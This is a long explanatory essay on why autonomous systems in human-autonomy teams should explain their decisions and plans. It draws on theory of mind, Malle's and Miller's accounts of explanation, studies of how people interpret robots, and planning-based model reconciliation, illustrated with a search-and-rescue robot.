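# Why autonomous systems should explain themselves to their human teammates: the psychological, sociotechnical and philosophical arguments

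## Human-autonomy teams and the three arguments for explanation

Human-autonomy teaming is the study of people working alongside machines that choose some of their own actions, such as robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents. Much of this research concerns communication, particularly whether a machine should explain to its human partners what it does and why. Researchers who favor explanation have offered three arguments. Very roughly, the psychological argument is that people understand other agents by attributing minds to them, the sociotechnical argument is that teams coordinate better when their members understand each other, and the philosophical argument is that a system ought to disclose its decisions and plans without waiting to be asked.

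Suppose a fire service sends a tracked robot into a collapsed building. The robot and its handler have a planned route down the main corridor to the stairwell. Halfway along, the robot turns into a side room without sending a message. It may have reached rubble that is missing from the handler's map, or picked up a faint heat source. Its position estimate may have drifted, so that it mistakes the side room for the stairwell. Or its battery may be low and the side room may be the quickest way out. In each case the handler's screen shows only a dot leaving a line, but depending on the cause, the handler may need to wait, send a medic, take over the controls or get a second robot ready.

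So the handler needs enough of the reason to pick a response, but not the sensor logs. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a self-driving car leaving its planned route could report that it is changing course because there is gridlock ahead. That would probably satisfy a passenger, and it is nearly enough for the handler, but she would also want to know where the robot is heading now, because her next move depends on it.

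### What makes a machine a teammate

A human-autonomy team has at least one person and one autonomous system, whose tasks depend on each other and serve a shared goal. The dependence matters most. A drill also serves its user's goal, but the user never has to work out what it will do next. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describe the move from automated to autonomous machines as a move from tools to teammates. They take from the psychologist Gary Klein and his co-authors four commitments that such a team requires: agreeing to work together, acting in ways the others can predict, being ready to take direction, and maintaining common ground, which is the knowledge that members know they share. The robot in the corridor stopped being predictable, and by saying nothing it also failed to maintain common ground.

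This definition excludes some people one might expect it to cover, such as the passenger of a self-driving car. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the passenger, who has no part in the driving, from the auxiliary driver, who can take part in it. Only the auxiliary driver is in a team with the car. The passenger has a strong interest in what the car does, but she has no task that depends on it. The distinction matters here because the three arguments were first made in the literature on cars.

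Omeiza and colleagues define an explanation as information that someone can understand and that serves as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome or event. It can be text, speech or pictures. Transparency is how far a person can see a system's state, aims, plans and reasoning. A system can be quite transparent without explaining anything. For example, a live map of the robot's new path makes the robot more transparent but doesn't tell the handler why the path changed.

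The other terms describe the handler's thinking. Her mental model is her picture of how the robot works, for instance that it searches rooms in order, and she uses it to predict what the robot will do. Theory of mind is her ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others ("it must have seen something in there") and to predict behaviour from them. She can do this with the robot whether or not it has anything like a mind. Situation awareness means perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. When the robot turns, she sees the turn but doesn't understand it and can't anticipate what comes next.

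Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Omeiza and colleagues describe how people leave a system unused when they trust it too little and use it for jobs it can't handle when they trust it too much. A good explanation may therefore lower trust. If the robot reports that it has lost track of its position, for example, the handler should rely on it less.

### Where the three arguments come from

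The labels go back to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey of self-driving cars by Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues. It briefly gives four perspectives on why these cars need to explain themselves. From the psychological perspective, the need comes mainly from traffic accidents and worries about safety. From the sociotechnical perspective, designers should centre the car on people and consider what its users already think and expect. From the philosophical perspective, explaining a decision can provide "descriptive information about the causal history of actions performed", particularly in critical situations. The legal perspective combines the other three into rules that manufacturers must follow, such as the European Union's data protection regulation.

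The three arguments are more like headings than arguments. The psychological entry contains very little psychology. The philosophical entry states what an explanation contains but mentions no duty to give one. The works that Atakishiyev and colleagues cite for it, by David Lewis, Tim Miller and Judea Pearl, concern what causes and explanations are.

Three years later, Kong and colleagues applied the list to teams. They credit the survey, which they cite by its first author's given name, Shahin, with three key reasons for using an explainable interface in human-autonomy teaming. An explainable interface is the layer that presents explanations to users and takes information back from them. The survey's list doesn't mention teams, so they credit it with more than it says. They also omit its legal perspective, although their next subsection covers regulation.

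The content also changed. In Kong and colleagues' version, explanation reduces accidents "by leveraging concepts like the Theory of Mind", an idea that is absent from the original entry. The sociotechnical reason now includes better collaboration. The philosophical reason changed most, and now holds that AI systems should "proactively provide explanations of their decisions and future strategies". The original remarked on what explanations contain, whereas this is a claim about what systems ought to do, and it covers plans as well as past actions. Nothing in the older passage corresponds to "proactively". The new claim is arguably more interesting for teams, since a teammate's plans matter at least as much as its history, but the cited entry contains no argument for it, only a line about causal history.

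Kong and colleagues cite one more paper for their psychological reason, *CX-ToM* (2021) by Akula, Wang and colleagues, which is about image recognition. In the experiment that tests theory of mind, a person sees a blurred photograph and has to decide, for example, whether the figure in it is running or walking. The machine has the sharp version. The person asks questions, such as where the left arm is, and the machine answers by unblurring a small circle of the picture. It chooses the circle partly by using a continually updated estimate of what the person has understood. Afterwards the person looks at new, sharp photographs and predicts what the machine will detect and miss in them. *CX-ToM* defines justified trust as the match between those predictions and the machine's real successes and failures.

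Akula and colleagues randomly assigned 120 people from a university psychology pool to three groups. One group used this explainer, one received answers alone, and one received answers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that counted most in the machine's decision. The group that used the explainer scored significantly higher on justified trust than each of the other two. The group with saliency maps scored no higher than the group that received answers alone.

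That is decent evidence that explanations help people predict what a machine will do when the machine tailors them to the listener. It is not evidence about accidents, since nobody in the photograph game could come to harm. In the psychological argument, a person attributes beliefs and goals to a machine, but here the theory of mind is mostly the machine's. The machine keeps a record of the person's beliefs, which isn't meant to capture the full state of a human mind, and the experiment measures the person's picture of the machine at the end. The machine explains only when the person asks.

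### The arguments as premises and conclusions

One sentence per argument leaves most of the steps out. A fuller version of the psychological argument might go like this:

1. People predict other agents by attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to them, and they do the same with machines. (Empirical)
2. When a machine gives no reasons, people often attribute the wrong ones. (Empirical)
3. Explanations correct these mistakes, so that people predict the machine better. (Empirical)
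4. People who predict the machine better have fewer accidents with it. (Empirical)
5. Those who build and run machines ought to prevent accidents when they can do so at a reasonable cost. (Moral)
6. Therefore the machine should give its teammates explanations that fit what they believe about it.

Few people will dispute the moral premise, so the argument depends on its factual claims. *CX-ToM* bears on step 3. The claim that better prediction leads to fewer accidents needs separate evidence, because a handler may understand why the robot turned and still have no time to respond.

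The sociotechnical argument moves from the individual to the team:

1. In a team the tasks depend on each other, so the members have to anticipate one another. (True by the definition of a team)
2. They anticipate better when their pictures of the task and of each other overlap. (Empirical)
3. Explanations from the machine create this overlap, and do so better than the alternatives for the effort they cost. (Empirical)
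4. Designers ought to fit the machine to the people who work with it. (Moral)
5. Therefore designers should build explanation into the team's way of working.

The comparison in step 3 is easy to overlook, and it seems to be the weakest point. A fire service could get some of the same overlap by training handlers and robots together, by improving the map display, or by buying a more predictable robot that sticks to the route, which would leave less to explain. Kong and colleagues also apply the argument in the other direction and want people to make their intentions clear to the machine. If the handler had told the robot that the side room was already searched, it might never have turned.

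For the philosophical argument the gap between the two surveys is so wide that a reconstruction has to add the moral steps from scratch:

1. An explanation gives a person information about what produced a decision, or about what the system plans and why. (A definition)
2. A teammate's decisions affect the person's safety, or work for which she has to answer. (Empirical)
3. Someone whom a decision affects in this way has a claim to the reasons for it. (Moral)
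4. Often she cannot tell that there is anything to ask about. (Empirical)
5. Where she cannot know to ask, the claim is met only if the reasons come unasked. (Moral)
6. Therefore the system should disclose its decisions and plans without waiting for a question.

Assigning duties to a robot is odd, so it is more natural to read the conclusion as a demand on the people who build and deploy it. The argument also implicitly requires the explanation to be faithful, that is, to report what actually produced the decision. A plausible story made up afterwards would not give the handler what she has a claim to under premise 3, however much it reassured her.

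Experiments can therefore support or weaken some of these arguments more than others. If a well-run trial found that explanations did not improve a team's results, it would seriously weaken the sociotechnical argument, and the psychological argument too if those results included accidents. The philosophical argument would still stand, just as a patient is entitled to know why a surgeon operated even if knowing doesn't help her heal faster. Even excellent trial results would not establish that anyone has a duty to explain.

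### Able to explain, explaining on request, explaining unasked

"The system should explain itself" can be any of three demands, and support for one is often no support for another.

The weakest demand is that a system should be able to explain. Omeiza and colleagues call this explainability, a system's ability to support explanations. They illustrate the need for it with a case from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communication technology. A self-driving car with nobody inside hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. Investigators need to know what the car observed and which road rules and signs it acted on. A car that records this information meets the demand even if it has never explained anything to people on the road.

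Omeiza and colleagues treat accountability as an exchange in which someone calls for an account and someone else gives it, and they want passengers to be able to ask for one on the spot. Explaining on request leaves the timing to the person, who knows how busy she is, but it also requires her to notice that something is wrong and have a moment to ask.

To explain events without being asked, a system needs a way to choose which ones deserve a message, and every message takes the person's attention, whether or not they wanted it. But an unprompted explanation can reach someone who doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Explaining unprompted and answering questions are separate abilities, and a system can have either without the other. For example, a car with a stock of ready-made announcements could report the gridlock unprompted but be unable to tell a passenger why it didn't take the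 bridge.

Kong and colleagues are less committed to unprompted explanation than their philosophical argument suggests. In discussing system architecture, they allow for a hybrid design that adds on-demand explanations to the ordinary controls, and they advise designers to consider the user's experience, the system's complexity and the user's mental load when choosing a design. This advice is sensible, but it's hard to reconcile with a general rule that systems should explain proactively.

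The arguments support different points on this scale. The psychological argument supports unasked explanation chiefly where the person is confidently wrong, because someone who thinks she knows why the robot turned won't ask. The sociotechnical argument supports whichever arrangement keeps the team coordinated with the least effort, which will vary with the job. In the philosophical argument, the claim to reasons alone supports only explanation on request, and the case for proactive explanation needs the further premises about people who cannot know to ask.

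In the collapsed building, whether the robot should explain a detour without being asked depends a lot on where the handler is looking. If she is watching the screen, she can see the robot leave its planned route and ask why, so a prompt answer may be all she needs. If she is helping a colleague over a beam, she doesn't know the robot has changed course, so it should send her a message unprompted. She probably wouldn't want a message for every piece of rubble it steers around on the way to the stairwell.

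## The psychological argument: people explain behaviour by attributing minds

When the handler sees on her screen that the robot has left its planned route, she probably assumes that it has seen something or is trying to get somewhere, rather than thinking about its motor commands. She chooses her response based on that assumption, so if the robot doesn't give its reasons, she has to act on her own guess about them.

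### Theory of mind and the intentional stance

The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in a 1978 article on whether chimpanzees have one. They showed a chimpanzee films of a person struggling with a problem, such as getting food that was out of reach, and let her choose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. Premack and Woodruff called the ability to attribute beliefs and desires a theory because nobody can observe these states directly, and because people can predict what others will do by attributing such states to them.

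The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the idea to anything whose behaviour it helps to predict, including machines. Taking what he called the "intentional stance" means working out what a thing ought to believe given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicting that it will act sensibly on both. The handler can do this with the robot. It has just passed the side room with its heat camera running, so it "believes" that something warm is in there. Its job is to find survivors, so it "wants" to look, and she predicts that it will go in.

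Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, distinguishes the intentional stance from casual talk about what robots want. Someone who says that the vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen may only be speaking figuratively, whereas someone who takes the intentional stance expects the machine to act rationally given its beliefs and desires. This expectation is easy to overlook, and robots can violate it in ways that people rarely do, for instance by circling in a doorway for ten minutes because two of their rules conflict.

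Dennett's definition "does not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires" (quoted in Datteri, 2025, *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*). The usual illustration is an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people attributed beliefs and desires to moving geometrical shapes, presumably without thinking that the shapes really had them.

Datteri doubts that attribution and conviction can be separated so easily. On his analysis, to attribute a belief to a robot is to hold that the robot has it, although people can also adopt the assumption knowingly, as one accepts a premise for the sake of argument. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, who study how people interpret robots, know of no evidence that such convictions affect how well people predict a robot. The convictions may well not matter for predicting the turn into the side room, but they could affect what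 the handler expects next. If "it saw a man" is her shorthand for a detection, she may expect less of the robot than if she means it literally and assumes the robot also understands that he is hurt.

### Malle's account of everyday explanations

According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, people distinguish what an agent did on purpose from what merely happened, and explain the two differently. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, set out his account and apply it to robots. Suppose a colleague looks at the handler's screen and asks why the robot is in the side room. She might give any of these answers:

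- "It thought there was someone in there." She cites a belief as the robot's reason.
- "It wanted to check a heat source." Here the reason is a desire.
- "The manufacturer built it to put possible casualties before the route." Malle calls this the causal history of reasons, meaning whatever lay behind the robot's beliefs and desires. (The philosopher David Lewis used "causal history" more broadly, for the causes of any event.)
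- "The door was open." This is an enabling factor, which tells the colleague how the robot managed to get in but not why it went.
- "Its left track slipped on wet tiles and swung it through the doorway." This is a plain cause, and it fits only if the robot didn't turn on purpose.

Malle's scheme sometimes classes as a reason what an engineer would call a plain cause. If the robot's position estimate has drifted and it has mistaken the side room for the stairwell, an engineer would call that a fault. In Malle's scheme the turn is still intentional, and the explanation is a reason that contains a false belief: "It thought this was the stairwell." The drift belongs to the causal history. This explanation is more useful to the colleague than "it malfunctioned", because he can predict that the robot will now look for stairs that aren't there.

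Malle also distinguishes between stating a belief with a mental verb ("it went in because it thought someone was there") and without one ("it went in because someone was there"). Leaving out the verb presents the belief as a fact. A search robot's detections can be wrong, so including the verb seems better.

People look for explanations when they themselves wonder why something happened or when they expect others to wonder, according to work by Malle and Joshua Knobe that Thellman and de Graaf cite. People explain themselves unasked because they expect others to wonder. To do the same at sensible moments, a robot would need some way to anticipate what its partner will find puzzling.

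### From people to machines

De Graaf and Malle applied this idea to machines in 2017. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) summarises their argument that people tend to attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, and therefore expect those agents to explain themselves in the terms people use for each other. De Graaf and Malle concluded that designers should build machines that explain themselves this way.

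This argument could fail in several ways. People might talk about robots as if they had minds but still prefer a technical readout from the robot. Or they might prefer to hear reasons, but predict the robot's behaviour no better after hearing them.

There is decent evidence that people talk about robots in this way. De Graaf and Malle began with a rating study, described in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024). Participants read about short behaviours, such as a nurse bringing a big present to an ill boy in hospital, and judged how desirable, intentional and surprising each one was. Each participant judged either only humans or only robots, and the two groups judged some behaviours differently. This check is useful because people who find an act stranger when a robot does it may explain it differently for that reason alone.

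In 2019 de Graaf and Malle analysed the wording of people's explanations of what robots did. Thellman and de Graaf cite that study and one by Thellman's group for the finding that people spontaneously use the same explanatory tools for robots as for humans. People might still use some of these tools more often for one than for the other.

The clearest figures on which explanations people prefer come from studies of driving. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) reports two studies, with more than 1,300 explanations in all. In the first, 54 people explained a vehicle's behaviour in 14 scenarios, and in the second, 382 people judged explanations of this kind. People rated explanations that gave a purpose significantly higher than counterfactual ones, which describe how things would have gone under other circumstances. The best predictor of how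 good and how trustworthy people found an explanation was how strongly it seemed to convey a purpose. It made no difference whether they thought a person or a machine was driving.

*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reports which explanations people expect robots to give. Most of the explanations that treated the robot as human-like referred to what it perceived, wanted or thought, and very few referred to its feelings or choices. The researchers suggest that these categories correspond roughly to Malle's beliefs, desires and causal histories, but they leave a formal comparison to later work.

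People seem to like explanations in terms of purposes and beliefs, and to expect them from machines. It is less clear whether such explanations help people predict what the machine will do. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) reports a study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal of how explanations affected people's ability to predict a system. People's ratings of an explanation did not match how much it helped them. The ratings from the driving experiments therefore can't show whether those explanations improved prediction. The photograph game of Akula and colleagues did measure prediction, but its explanations were unblurred patches of an image, not descriptions of beliefs or goals.

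### What Miller's review adds

Malle's account describes what goes into an explanation of behaviour, but covers less fully which of the many true explanations a person wants to hear. Partly to answer this question, Miller (2018) surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He criticised most researchers who build explainable systems for relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is, although experts on a system are badly placed to judge what a lay user needs.

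Miller's best-known finding is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened instead of some other event Q, which Miller calls the foil. In his running example, a program that classifies pictures of arthropods has labelled one as a spider, and the user asks why it isn't a beetle. The answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The number of eyes would also separate the two, but one difference is enough. If the user had asked why it isn't an octopus, the number of legs wouldn't have helped, and the right answer would have been that the program only classifies arthropods.

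People often leave the foil unsaid. When the handler asks "why are you in there?", she may mean "and not on the way to the stairwell" or "and not in the room next door, where we heard knocking". An answer to one of these questions can be useless for the other. In the study of expected robot explanations, only two explanations mentioned an alternative action. This is only weak evidence against Miller, because he allows the foil to stay implicit. If he is right, a robot needn't mention the foil but must still guess which one its partner has in mind.

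Explanations are also selective. People rarely want the complete cause of an event, and pick out one or two causes in a somewhat biased way. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024), a preprint, sketches how a machine might do the same in layers. When a person asks an agent why it moved up, it answers that it wanted a sponge. It adds more only if the person asks again, first that it believed the sponges were up there, and then that it could see one in the upper part of its view.

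Miller also argues that probabilities are less persuasive than causes. "Most things with this heat pattern are people" is an unsatisfying explanation unless it is backed by a cause. Robots should still report their uncertainty, even when it explains little, because a handler with one medic left to send needs to know whether a detection is nearly certain or no better than a coin toss.

Finally, explanations are social. One party passes knowledge to another, and the explainer chooses what to say based on what they think the other already believes. Miller is generalising here from how people explain things to each other. This requirement is demanding for a machine, because the machine also needs a theory of mind.

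### Two directions, and a false belief

"Theory of mind" can therefore refer to the handler's model of the robot or the robot's model of the handler. The psychological argument starts from the handler's model, but the robot needs some model of her to correct her mistakes, like the one the machine had in the photograph game.

Suppose the robot stops in the corridor beside an office with a glass wall. On the colour video, the handler can see a man lying on the office floor. The robot detects people only with its heat camera, and ordinary window glass blocks the radiation that such cameras pick up, so it has detected nobody. It has stopped because a fallen cabinet blocks the corridor and it is computing a way round. The handler concludes that it has found the man. She expects it to mark his position for the medics and stay with him, and she turns to another task. At this point:

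- The handler believes, correctly, that there is a man in the office.
- The robot has no record of a man.
- The handler believes, wrongly, that the robot has found him.
- The robot has no record of what the handler believes about it.

A minute later the robot backs away and leaves, and nobody has marked the man's position.

Suppose the robot had sent the message "I have stopped because a cabinet is blocking the corridor." This is true and short, gives a reason, and answers the natural contrastive question of why the robot stopped instead of driving on. By the standards of Malle and Miller, it is a good explanation. But it doesn't correct the handler's mistake, because she can easily take the cabinet as another reason for stopping, in addition to the man. She needed to know that the heat camera had found nobody and can't see through glass. The robot would have had reason to tell her this only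 if it could work out that she might have seen somebody it hadn't. Algorithms that model a person's beliefs about a task are designed to fill this kind of gap. The handler could also have filled it by telling the robot about the man.

### Crediting robots with perceptions and beliefs they lack

The glass office is an instance of what Thellman and Ziemke call the perceptual belief problem. A person who takes the intentional stance has to work out what the robot believes, so she has to know what it can perceive. She can mostly tell what another person perceives from where they are looking. Robots perceive the world differently, and people may not readily understand how. Explanations can add to the problem, because perception is among the things people most expect robots to cite. "I saw something in there" is natural to say and easy to follow, but the listener will probably assume that the robot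 sees as she does.

Thellman and de Graaf point out that a robot must also describe the objects in its explanations so that a person can identify them. The robot's software can identify a heat source by its map coordinates, but those coordinates don't help a firefighter who is looking at a row of doors.

People also attribute beliefs about beliefs. A robot's belief that a ball is under a red cup would be a first-order belief, about the physical world, while its belief that someone is trying to trick it would be a second-order belief, about another mind. *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) reports in full an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a person trying to deceive Pepper, a humanoid robot. While Pepper was distracted, the person moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. Of the viewers, 19% attributed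 Pepper's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots mostly work with beliefs about things in their surroundings and have no functional theory of mind, so these viewers probably expected more of Pepper than it could do.

In a later task in which people divided resources with the robot, those who had credited it with the second-order belief were less willing to accept offers from it that they considered unfair. But the experiment compared people who happened to interpret the video differently, and those inclined to see suspicion in a robot may also bargain differently. About one in five viewers made this mistake with a humanoid robot in a scene about trickery. People might make it less often with a tracked robot in a collapsed building.

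Thellman and de Graaf go further and doubt that robots can correct such second-order mistakes if they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. They draw on a computational model of five-year-olds' errors in similar tasks, which seems rather indirect support for a claim about robots.

These findings support the claim that people attribute the wrong things to machines, which the psychological argument depends on. But they also raise a problem for the recommendation that machines should explain themselves in terms of beliefs and goals, because such language may encourage the error. A robot that reports what it "thought" and "wanted" gives its partner a reason to keep using the model of a human colleague, including the parts that don't apply to the robot.

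### Explaining more exactly

Defenders of the argument can reply that this calls for better explanations, not fewer. If people misjudge what a robot perceives, it should tell them what it perceived and which sensors it used. Sado and colleagues write that, in training, an agent that reveals its actual beliefs and goals may make trainees aware of their false assumptions about it, much as people learn in emergencies that they had misread a colleague's motives.

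The reply is convincing for some machines. Many agents have a belief-desire-intention architecture, in which the software stores explicit entries for what the agent takes to be true and what it is trying to achieve. Such an agent can log these entries and, on request, select the ones behind a given action. When it reports that it "believed" a door was open, the word refers to a log entry that led to the action. The agent can report this accurately, and an engineer can check it.

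A neural network trained to steer a robot may contain no such entries. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* proposes inferring such systems' intentions from their observed behaviour, while granting that they have no real beliefs or intentions. It acknowledges that doing this from observation alone is still an open problem. Even a successful method would yield only a description that fits the behaviour, and two quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. An explanation on this basis could therefore help a partner predict the robot in ordinary conditions but mislead her when conditions change. The philosophical argument also requires an explanation to identify what actually produced the decision, which this method doesn't guarantee.

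Exactness also conflicts with Miller's findings about selection. The handler doesn't want a list of everything the heat camera can't see through. An exact explanation is useful if it is exact about the point she has wrong, and otherwise it mostly gives her more to read. In the office, she needed one sentence about glass. An exact explanation doesn't have to be technical, either. "My heat camera found nobody, and it can't see through glass" is more exact than "I saw nobody", and any firefighter can follow it.

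So the reply works, but to explain itself only where it matters, the robot has to know or guess what its partner has got wrong. Designers can anticipate a few of these mistakes and, for example, have the robot send the sentence about glass whenever it stops beside a window. For the rest, the robot has to keep track of what the person believes.

### Whether language models track a partner's beliefs

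Language models are the obvious candidates for this job because they can follow a conversation and phrase an answer to suit the listener. Researchers often test them with written versions of the ball-and-cup story. Somebody moves the ball while a character looks away, and the model has to predict where the character will search. The right answer is where the character last saw the ball. Small changes to the story can reverse the answer. If the cups are transparent, for instance, the character can see where the ball is and will search there.

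Models have done well on tasks of this kind. However, *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers on autonomous agents, cautions that performance remains sensitive to how a task is formulated, and that success on benchmarks doesn't establish robust social reasoning over a sustained interaction. A model may give a plausible account of what someone intends but fail to keep it consistent, or fail to revise it properly when new evidence arrives. The review summarises other people's experiments and gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large these weaknesses are in the strongest current models.

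For a search that lasts an hour, consistency matters more than the single story. At the start, the handler believes that the robot will take the main corridor. Twenty minutes in, she has learned about the cabinet from the video, but not about the heat source upstairs, because that message arrived while she was on the radio. To choose its next message well, a model would have to keep track of which of these things she knows, detect when she learns another, and keep her beliefs separate from those of the medic who has just joined the channel. Mirsky and colleagues also raise this last difficulty, saying that when several people are involved, a system has to represent whose belief it is tracking, the evidence for it and whether it is still current.

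They suggest combining language models with an explicit record of the partner's beliefs and goals. The model generates guesses about what the handler might believe, and the record stores each guess with its evidence and uncertainty. This would at least let an engineer see where the robot misunderstood the handler. They also recommend testing whether these systems anticipate people and recover from misunderstandings over time and with different partners, instead of testing them only on isolated questions.

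When the record is too uncertain, Mirsky and colleagues want the system to recognise this and ask for clarification or hold back. In the corridor, a robot that had stopped beside a glass wall could ask the handler whether she can see anyone inside. It would only need a reason to think she might have a better view, not an accurate model of her beliefs.

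## Formal models: explaining by correcting a teammate's beliefs about the task

With a record of the handler's beliefs, the robot at the glass-walled office could have worked out which message she needed. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal, call their method for this model reconciliation. The robot explains a plan by correcting whichever of the person's beliefs about the task make the plan look wrong.

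Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed the method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* because earlier planning systems justified a plan using only their own model of the task, which the paper calls a soliloquy. Such an explanation may satisfy an engineer who is debugging the planner and knows its model, but it does little for someone who understands the task differently.

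### Two models of the same task

A planning model contains the facts at the start, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and a plan is optimal in a model if no other plan in that model has a lower cost.

Model reconciliation needs two such models. R is the robot's own. H is the person's model of the robot's task, meaning what she takes the robot's situation, goal and abilities to be. Let cost(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and best(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot chooses a plan that is optimal in its own model:

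> cost(π, R) = best(R)

The plan looks wrong to the person if her model contains a cheaper one:

> cost(π, H) > best(H)

An explanation is a set of corrections, E, each of which brings one item in H into line with R. After all of them, the plan should be optimal in her model too:

> cost(π, H + E) = best(H + E)

The corrections can concern actions as well as facts. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive over and put the block down. When the robot tucks in its arm first, that looks like wasted effort. One correction, that driving requires a tucked arm, makes the plan optimal in the person's model. She doesn't need to know about the torso for this plan, because tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

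### Three routes

Suppose the search robot has to carry a medical kit to the far stairwell and can choose between three routes.

| Route | True time, as in the robot's model | Time the handler believes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22 minutes | 10 minutes |
| B | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| C | 19 minutes | 14 minutes |

The two models also differ on where the robot's charger is. The robot takes B, but the handler expected A, and in her model B wastes 6 minutes.

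If the robot corrects only the handler's time for A, to 22 minutes, she expects C, which she still puts at 14. B now looks 2 minutes too slow instead of 6. Under the 2017 paper's basic definition, this is an explanation, though an incomplete one, because the gap only has to shrink. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the same approach, requires the gap to close. If the robot corrects only C, the handler still expects A and the gap stays at 6 minutes, so this isn't an explanation under either definition. B looks right to her only after both corrections. The robot can leave out the charger because it doesn't affect the route times.

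The handler was already right about B, the route the robot took. Her mistakes were about the other routes, so the robot would have told her nothing new by describing B, even though that seems the natural way for it to explain itself.

### Complete, minimal and monotonic explanations

An explanation is complete if it makes the plan optimal in the person's model. The simplest complete explanation lists every difference between the models, which here means three corrections, including the one about the charger. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a model patch, and for a large building it could be very long. They also define a plan patch, which covers only the actions in the plan. This is easy to compute but may be incomplete, and in the route example it is empty.

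A minimal complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's model, in this case A and C. To find it, the algorithm starts from her model and tries out corrections from the robot's model, solving the planning problem again each time, until the robot's plan is optimal in the resulting model. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) ran this search on a laptop for ten standard test problems. Each took between 29 seconds and just over five minutes, and a handler waiting for an answer would probably have acted by then.

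Several sets of corrections can tie for smallest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, reports that users valued some explanations more than others that were equivalent in theory. Counting corrections ranks these explanations equally, although designers can give them different weights.

Miller found that everyday explanations are contrastive and selective. In these models, a complete explanation is contrastive, with every other plan as the foil, and a minimal one is selective. If the handler names her foil, the robot can often say less. Correcting her belief about A fully answers "why not A?", although she may then ask about C.

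The third property is monotonicity. An explanation is monotonic if the plan stays optimal in the handler's model whichever of the remaining differences she learns about later. The original example doesn't show why this matters, so suppose she has made two mistakes about C. She doesn't know about rubble that adds 5 minutes to the route, and she thinks a locked door adds 10. She therefore expects C to take 24 minutes, when it would take 19. Correcting her belief about A is now enough, because B at 16 minutes beats both A at 22 and C at 24. But if she later learns that the door is open, she will expect C to take 14 minutes, and B will look wrong again.

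A monotonic explanation would mention the rubble as well. She would then estimate 29 minutes for route C, or 19 once she knew about the door, so B would remain the best route either way. This requires an extra correction that she doesn't need yet, but it is probably worthwhile in a long operation, where the robot may have to mention the door when it explains a later trip. The guarantee covers only facts in the robot's model, so if a ceiling comes down on route B, the earlier explanation will no longer justify the plan.

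### Doing what the person expects

The robot could also avoid the need to explain by behaving much as the person expects, which planning researchers call explicable behaviour. In the example, the robot would take A, as the handler expects, and lose 6 minutes compared with B. This is a formal version of the more predictable robot that a fire service might buy instead of one that explains itself, and the formula can be used to calculate how much is lost by choosing predictability.

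The team loses more than the 6 minutes. The handler expects the robot after 10 minutes but it arrives after 22, so she is surprised anyway, only later. She also still believes that A is quick, and may send a medic that way.

Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, distinguish explicable behaviour from predictable and legible behaviour, which people easily confuse with it. Behaviour is predictable if the observer can tell which plan the robot is following, and legible if she can tell which goal it is pursuing. If the handler thought that A and B both took 10 minutes, either route would be explicable, but she couldn't predict which one the robot would take. Legibility helps when she doesn't know the goal. For example, a robot that might be heading for any of three rooms can reveal its goal by moving early towards the side of the corridor where only that room lies.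 In the route example the handler already knows the goal, so she would learn nothing from legible movement.

A robot can also mix conforming with explaining. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner choose the plan and the explanation together. Among the plans that the robot can carry out and that are optimal in H + E, it minimises

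> |E| + α × (cost(π, R) − best(R))

Here |E| is the number of corrections, the bracket is the cost of conforming, and α is the number of corrections that one lost minute is worth. The three routes then score as follows:

| Route | Corrections needed | Minutes lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 6 | 6α |
| C | the time for A | 3 | 1 + 3α |
| B | the times for A and C | 0 | 2 |

If a correction counts as 3 minutes (α = 1/3), all three routes score 2. The robot should take B and explain if a correction counts as less than 3 minutes, and take A and say nothing if it counts as more. With these numbers, C is never the only best choice. If C actually took 18 minutes, it would be the best choice whenever a correction counted as between 2 and 4 minutes.

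In a rescue, two short corrections surely matter less than 6 minutes, so the robot should normally take B. A weak radio link could change that, and Chakraborti and colleagues mention a robot in a collapsed building and a rover on Mars as machines that may do better to conform. But the formula includes only the burden on the robot, not the handler's effort in reading the corrections or working out what the robot is doing.

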